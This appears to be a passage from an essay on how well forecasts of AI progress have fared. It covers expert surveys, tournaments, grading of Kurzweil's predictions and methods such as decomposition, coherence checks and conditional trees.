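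LEAP asked which scenario would be the *best match*, although each has so many details that none is likely to come true in full. A world in which AI cures cancer but writes mediocre novels might still be closest to the rapid scenario, and a world with no progress after 2025 would count as slow. Every possible future therefore belongs to one of the three scenarios, and their probabilities should add up to 100%.

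This approach produces forecasts that are hard to compare when readers interpret a scenario very differently. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the slow scenario is so advanced that it makes rapid progress seem normal. A co-author of the report replied that the panelists understood "slow" to include anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while the critic considered it close to AGI.

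There was also a mistake in how the institute reported the answers. It originally announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. What the panelists had actually estimated was the *percentage of panelists* who would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Two experts with very different beliefs could both have answered 23% for "rapid":

- One is certain that opinion will be divided, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid" and most of the others choosing "moderate".
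- The other thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the entire panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does.

The first expert gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance. Election forecasts also involve both a expected vote share and a chance of winning. For example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

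After titotal and the forum critic pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report in late 2025. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this problem, because panelists gave a probability that the vote would exceed 50%.

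### Economic forecasts that depend on AI progress

In a study published in March 2026, researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked how AI would affect the American economy, including under specific scenarios for AI progress. They surveyed about 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The participants were economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual economic growth of only 2.5%.

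Anyone who forecasts both overall growth and growth under each scenario can check the answers against each other, because the overall average has to equal the average across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an economist gives slow progress a 30% chance with 2% growth, moderate progress 45% with 2.5% growth, and rapid progress 25% with 4% growth:

0.3 × 2% + 0.45 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.7%

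If the same economist's average forecast for overall growth is 2%, at least one of the numbers has to change. But a *median* forecast of 2.5% would be consistent, because the less likely rapid scenario raises the average and has little effect on the median. An economist can therefore give an unremarkable median forecast for growth and still take an economic explosion seriously.

Morningstar also reports that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Here too, the share of people who expect something is different from the average probability they give it. If 61 out of 100 economists gave something a 60% chance and the other 39 gave it 10%, most of them would expect it to happen, but their average probability would be about 40%.

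### Measuring belief and measuring accuracy

The AI Impacts surveys are fairly good evidence of what AI researchers believe when asked a particular question. In 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% responded. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI researchers as a group may be too optimistic about their own field, but the one large timing bias that AI Impacts could measure among respondents makes the survey's forecasts later. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

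These results show that, contrary to some common claims, AI researchers did not dismiss the possibility of near-term AGI, but most of them did not expect it within a few years. In 2023, when researchers were asked for the date by which machines would have a 10% chance of mastering every task, the median answer was only five years away.

A larger sample can't show whether those beliefs are accurate. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but individual researchers still disagreed as widely as before. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, surveying another 10,000 of them would make the average more precise without correcting the error. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts recommends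 treating the dates as rough estimates.

The inconsistency also doesn't show whether the answers are too early or too late. Someone who believes in a near-term singularity can dismiss 2116 as the result of a strange question, and a skeptic can do the same with 2047. Choosing between them requires comparing past forecasts with what happened. The results so far mostly favor the earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, and Todd found that both also underestimated progress in the eighteen months to October 2026.

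## How past technology and AI forecasts turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and for half a century every prediction that came due failed. In contrast, most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored since 2022 underestimated progress, but these recent forecasts are mostly about test scores and revenue a few years ahead.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the 50% year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and none had come true.

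The record up to 2012, with zero successes and fifteen failures, could only have contained failures, because until human-level AI arrives, only people who predicted too early a date can be proved wrong. A forecast of 2100 can't be proved wrong before that year unless human-level AI arrives first, in which case every forecast of a later date will also be wrong. The record therefore shows that some people were much too early, but not whether forecasters as a group tend to be early or late.

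About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. This looks like guesswork, though a forecaster who always gave AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year, if it hadn't happened yet, would also keep putting the median date twenty years away. But at that rate, the chance of sixty years without success was only 1 in 8, so forecasters should have lowered their yearly estimate as the decades passed.

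Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a mislabeled spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

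Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse and don't show which group is more accurate.

Vinge's prediction that the singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030 hasn't failed yet. He gave specific years because a critic had noted that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising the same thing within thirty years. He kept the same range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) instead of pushing it back.

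Vinge's forecast is still hard to grade. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he wrote that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. A strict grader would call this false, but a generous one might say the means existed by then even if the intelligence didn't. Vinge also said only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside his range, which could mean he was 70% or 95% sure. If 2030 passes without a singularity, his Brier score would be 0.49 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

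### Five grades for Ray Kurzweil

In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009 and of 2019 in enough detail for others to extract 277 separate statements. His success rate depends heavily on who does the grading:

| Grader | What they graded | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
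| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | about 24% |
| Dan Luu, a blogger | A list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia | 7% |

Armstrong organized the first volunteer assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The volunteers rated each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and the first two ratings count as right in the table. Kurzweil himself counted 12 predictions as right that were off by a year or two. Without them, his own figure would be 78%.

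The volunteers who graded the 2019 statements used the same five ratings. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* includes their instructions, which were to ignore how obvious a prediction was but to consider its date. "People will breathe oxygen" would therefore count as true. A prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true.

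Much of the disagreement comes from predictions with several parts. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% by correctly predicting that most local roads wouldn't change. If the passage were counted as one forecast, it would be false, because both parts would have to be true.

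Armstrong had earlier graded ten of the predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil only 10% to 20%, and explained that he required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong accepted one that was mostly right. The gap in scores grows quickly with the number of parts. If predictions have three parts, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, a grader who scores the parts separately will on average report a 50% success rate, and a grader who requires all three will report 12.5%.

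Splitting up predictions can hurt or help a forecaster's score. If one mistaken assumption leads to four false statements, a grader who lists them separately will count four failures, while Kurzweil might count one. Someone who correctly predicts faster computers can list laptops, supercomputers and software separately and get credit for three successes.

Luu also graded other futurists and found that 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions and 10% of Patrick Dixon's came true. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's bad predictions and making very cautious ones of his own. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu chose the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked the successful forecasters from memory, so comparing the two groups isn't a fair test of their methods.

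Luu blames many of Kurzweil's errors on his belief that progress in almost everything will keep accelerating. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Like many singularity forecasts, Kurzweil's prediction starts with a current rate, assumes that the rate will keep growing, and calculates when it will cross a threshold.

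Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. A reader of Armstrong's post noted in 2020 that live captions and translation apps had become practical only in the previous few years, and that few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to be widely used. Grading such predictions only by year counts them as failures even when the technology arrives soon afterward. For a forecast of a singularity in 2027, whether it happens at all may matter much more than a five-year delay.

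### Why long-range records are hard to learn from

The foundation Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead, so it reviewed past forecasting exercises and commissioned a new analysis by Mullins (2018). Its review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, reports that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. The few systematic studies, including Kott and Perconti (2018), shared many of the same weaknesses.

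Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast was that automation would progress by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A grader would have to decide how many robots are enough, and whether a machine has a high IQ if it plays chess brilliantly and can do nothing else. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to check.

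Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their success rates don't show how well calibrated they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. There is usually no good baseline either, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the existing trend, so even a high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Mullins used random-guessing baselines, but Open Philanthropy's reviewer found them unconvincing and rejected them.

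Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems, since he asked precise questions with a fixed set of answers. But when he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates. Accuracy fell toward chance over three to five years, though by less than people citing the study often claim. The forecasts covered elections, economic growth and military spending, so they are weak evidence about technology forecasts.

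### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided many of these weaknesses. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities on 172 precisely worded questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

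| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

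The four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more. Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 65, but this overstates the difference because the same advance in language models helped produce all four.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that people always underestimate new technology would have made them worse.

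Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The typical participant didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

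Forecasts of the Olympiad medal became much better as the event approached. Three years before AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the superforecasters had given it about one chance in 43. By March 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025, though the question drew only 21 forecasters. It requires a language model that the public can use, so its date isn't directly comparable, but these forecasters clearly expected the result.

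### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict that year's progress. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at *every* task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
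|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
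| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for a clear miss on Cybench and a modest overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and it had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents therefore had to predict much less progress than the table suggests.

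The respondents did worst on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and $6.4 billion would have been closer. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the better starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold. They expected AI to change the world within a few years, yet still underestimated how much customers would pay for it in the next twelve months.

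The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category. The average Brier score for the three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three forecasts are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that respondents were better at extrapolating test scores than at predicting how a company would rate its models' risks.

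### Longer forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecast errors on the same benchmark grew quickly as the forecast period lengthened. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked LEAP's experts to predict the best FrontierMath score by 2030. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. AI had therefore passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early, although their one-year forecast had been almost exactly right.

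Forecasts of METR's time horizon also fell behind quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long the horizon would be at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With seven months left in the year, the horizon had already grown by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert predicted.

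Superforecasters were more skeptical than experts in 2022, but this was no longer true for every question. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with the same reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030. A group that predicted too little progress in one round may since have corrected its mistake, so its past error isn't a reliable basis for adjusting its next forecast.

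Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He had also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early. He predicted 23% on a set of hard programming problems by the same date, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. For three of his formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and the two that missed both underestimated progress.

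Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

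His comparison is useful because he checks many groups over the same period, but he chose the questions and is one of the people being judged. Progress was also unusually fast during that period. In a slow period, the same groups might all look too optimistic.

### A famous problem, expected around 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

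The researchers' median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of a solution by 2026. If the hazard rate had been the same every year, that chance would have been about 4% by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but this one and the benchmark results together suggest that the researchers' hazard rate was far too low.

LEAP's experts did better in 2025. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, though a quarter of them put the chance below 30%. The median forecast earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the success came. If the 60% is spread evenly over the period in the same way, it implies only about a 6% chance of success by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by December 2027.

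A few people expected faster progress. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but when thousands of people make predictions, somebody will usually be right. His success is stronger evidence of good judgment if he made many forecasts and most of them were right.

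Armstrong and Sotala had given a reason to expect errors like this. They argued that project managers can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but hardly anyone can estimate when a new insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs new insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. Todd had also thought that producing new insights might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. The Navier–Stokes solution weakens this argument for a long delay before a singularity, but it doesn't make it easier to predict when the remaining insights will come.

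### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen. It is too early to judge their boldest predictions. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the LEAP panel rejected such early dates.

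If Todd's rule also applied to longer periods, a leader's prediction at the end of 2025 that AGI was two years away would have implied two to six years, or late 2027 to late 2031. But the rule is based on near-term claims made during eighteen months of fast progress. A leader who is only slightly early about the next product can still be decades early about AGI, which may need something that no current trend measures.

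Todd may also have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, though a formula that predicted no change would have done equally well. Many of them underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but that didn't lead to errors in their GDP forecasts.

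This may be because large economic effects take longer, as they did with electricity, in which case the faster progress will show up in the figures later. Or benchmarks may measure skills that are worth less in ordinary jobs than they appear to be. Use of AI at work slightly favors the first explanation. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, but the difference is far too small to show which explanation is right.

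### From benchmarks to a singularity

AI can score well on a benchmark without automating the work it represents, as happened with RE-Bench. METR designed RE-Bench to track the automation of AI research, and in 2025 AI scored above the level of human experts on it, yet AI companies still needed their researchers. The problems in RE-Bench are self-contained and give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once. A forecaster who predicted the score correctly but assumed that automated research would immediately follow would have been wrong.

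In the 2025 survey, people who expected AGI sooner predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected AGI later did very slightly better, which could easily be chance. A year of scores therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's view of AGI.

One reason is that people can agree about the benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still believe that most of the work of reaching AGI lies in abilities they don't measure.

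The 2022 tournament produced a similar result for long-term risks. All the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were close to zero. The views of the best short-term forecasters therefore can't settle the argument about long-term risk. Many of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI, though, so skill at AI forecasting may still be useful for judging AI risk.

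Good short-term forecasters can also be inconsistent about distant events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a follow-up survey of the tournament's participants. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

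The tournament's AGI questions will eventually provide a more relevant test, although their wording will affect the result. One asks when a single AI system will meet four conditions: passing a two-hour conversation test against determined questioners, answering questions expertly in many fields, solving programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learning a particular Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060, and the median expert said 2046. Because the forecast is conjunctive, a system that easily met the first three conditions would not count if nobody had trained it on the Atari game.

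Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. If Bostrom says so, that result will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

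## Methods for making and checking a calibrated forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria (a written rule that decides whether it came true) before anyone can give it a meaningful probability. It is easy to check whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, because the question includes a specific person and date. The forecast "AI will take over AI research by 2028 and progress will explode" still needs resolution criteria because it has no judge or threshold.

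### Writing the question

The criteria for a conjunctive forecast should state whether every part must come true, and whether the parts must happen at the same company or only by the same date. They should also name who decides, and what happens if the evidence never appears.

Small differences in wording can change the answer to a forecasting question. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models write short-term questions that bear on larger ones. Among pairs of very similar questions with numerical thresholds, 84% used different thresholds and 24% had different answers. After the Louvre jewel theft, one model asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another asked whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The police arrested two suspects on October 25, and the charges came four days later. If both questions had closed on October 27,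 the answer to the first would have been yes and the answer to the second no.

Anyone forecasting a test score should specify which version of a model counts. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released to the public.

Even careful criteria can fail if nobody publishes the necessary data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions. A human expert checked 100 of them and had to cancel three, all because a required source had no data. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions. Forecasts about automated research at a private company are especially prone to this problem, so their criteria should include a second source or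 a rule that missing evidence counts as "no".

### Estimating the whole before the parts

It helps to write down a probability for the whole claim before estimating its parts, since a forecaster who has already seen the product of their probabilities will find it hard to form a separate opinion. A base rate is a good starting point. For example, Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" was almost always no.

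The forecaster then estimates the probability of each part and combines them with the chain rule. If the first estimate for the whole was 25% and the product is 10%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The first estimate may have been about an easier claim, or the forecaster may have overlooked an obstacle. The product may instead be too low because the forecaster gave every part a cautious figure. The forecaster has to recheck the estimates to find out which.

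### Experiments on decomposition

Researchers call breaking an estimate into parts decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested it on 280 people and ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated several components, which the researchers then combined. The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low for six of the quantities:

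| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four below 5,000. People have little feeling for very large numbers, so smaller components were easier to judge. For Argentine immigration, however, they were as unsure about each component as about the total, and multiplying the components made the errors worse. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors that the components share.

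In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found that breaking a quantity into components didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's middle estimates or the calibration of their ranges. Participants gave a range of possible values for each quantity, either directly or by estimating its components, which some of them chose themselves. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and decomposed estimates too high.

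Unlike these quantities, probabilities can't exceed 100%. If the right probability for automated research by 2028 is 40%, nobody can overestimate it by a factor of 93. Decomposition therefore has less error to correct when a probability is in the middle of the range. It may help more with very unlikely events, where people's intuition is also poor, but MacGregor and Armstrong didn't test that.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports the most encouraging result for probabilities. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Instead of judging a statement's probability directly, they could judge it with and without some related event, then combine the answers. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that governments slow AI development, a 10% chance of AGI if they do, and a 40% chance if they don't. The overall probability of AGI is then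 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. In the study, probabilities built this way were more accurate and more consistent than direct ones, because combining the judgments reduced random errors and made the answers less extreme. Multiplying the probabilities of ten stages is riskier, because every stage pushes the result further toward zero.

Breaking questions into parts has also had mixed results for AI forecasters. Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the original question. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, though some of the gain may have come from the additional research, part of which took place two days later. Two years earlier, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a model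 forecast less accurately when it broke a question into parts than when it was given a single simple prompt.

None of these experiments multiplied the probabilities of a long chain of yes-or-no stages, so they don't show whether the method used for the 0.4% estimate is accurate. They do suggest treating the product as one piece of evidence about the overall probability. Gemini 3 Pro used its subforecasts as evidence in this way, and its final answer didn't have to equal their product.

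### Coherence checks

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Anyone can check this without waiting for the outcome:

| What to compare | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its parts | "A and B" can't be more probable than A or than B | A 30%, A and B 35% |
| Two deadlines | The later deadline can't have the lower probability | By 2028 20%, by 2030 15% |
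| All possible outcomes | If exactly one must happen, they add up to 100% | By 2030 40%, later 40%, never 40% |
| Conditional and joint forecasts | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50%, 60%, and 20% instead of 30% |
| Forecasts with and without a milestone | Their weighted average equals the overall forecast | Milestone 50%, then 40% or 10%, but 20% overall instead of 25% |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten consistency rules to AI models. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. For each party, a gambler sells the model a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents.

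An inconsistency counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, and 41% of the checks on conditional and joint forecasts. Models with fewer violations on the conditional check tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions. The check on opposites was much less informative, with a correlation of −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. A model can pass that check by answering 50% to every question.

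Later models still make such mistakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists inconsistent probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on pairs of questions, such as whether Russia will control at least 70% of the Donbas and whether it will control at least 75%. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different models each estimated the probability of one possible outcome of New York's 2026 election for governor, and the three probabilities added up to 134%. A staged AI forecast could also become inconsistent if a chip analyst, a lawyer and a programmer each estimate one stage without agreeing on their assumptions.

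By contrast, most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on consistency between the possible outcomes of a single event. Consistency may be easier when a model is given all the outcomes at once.

Removing an inconsistency is easy, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one rule, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They wrote related versions of each question, had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer them all, and trained a smaller model to read the probabilities *and the reasoning* together before revising them. The table compares this with other ways of adjusting the same forecasts, where a negative number is an improvement:

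| Method | Brier score | Violations between nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A person whose forecasts conflict should likewise reread the arguments behind them, because changing the numbers until they agree can leave the mistake in place.

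### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging forecasts cancels part of their random error, which is why the average of ten runs of the same AI forecaster beats a single run. It can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. Averaging their predictions would also give a date that is too late.

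A technology forecaster does better to average methods that are likely to make different mistakes, such as a base rate, a staged estimate and an extrapolation of recent trends. The more trustworthy methods can get more weight.

A forecaster who averages several staged estimates should first multiply the stage probabilities within each estimate, just as an analyst of the LEAP survey has to multiply each person's answers before combining the results across people.

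### Choosing milestones with conditional trees

Long-term forecasts are easier to revise sensibly if the forecaster decides in advance what would change them. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees for this purpose. A forecaster starts with a long-term question and names an earlier event that might shift the answer. The tree splits into one branch where the event happens and one where it doesn't, and the forecaster gives the long-term question a new probability on each. Further events can split the branches again.

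A good milestone has to be reasonably likely as well as important. If robots seized a capital city next year, almost everyone would change their mind about AI risk, but waiting for that event is a poor way to learn anything. The *value of information* accounts for both considerations. Dai and colleagues define it with a measure of uncertainty called entropy, H:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

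Value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the current forecast, q is the chance of the milestone, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts if it does and doesn't happen. Entropy measures uncertainty, from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at a probability of 50%, so the formula gives how much the forecaster expects uncertainty to fall after learning whether the milestone happened.

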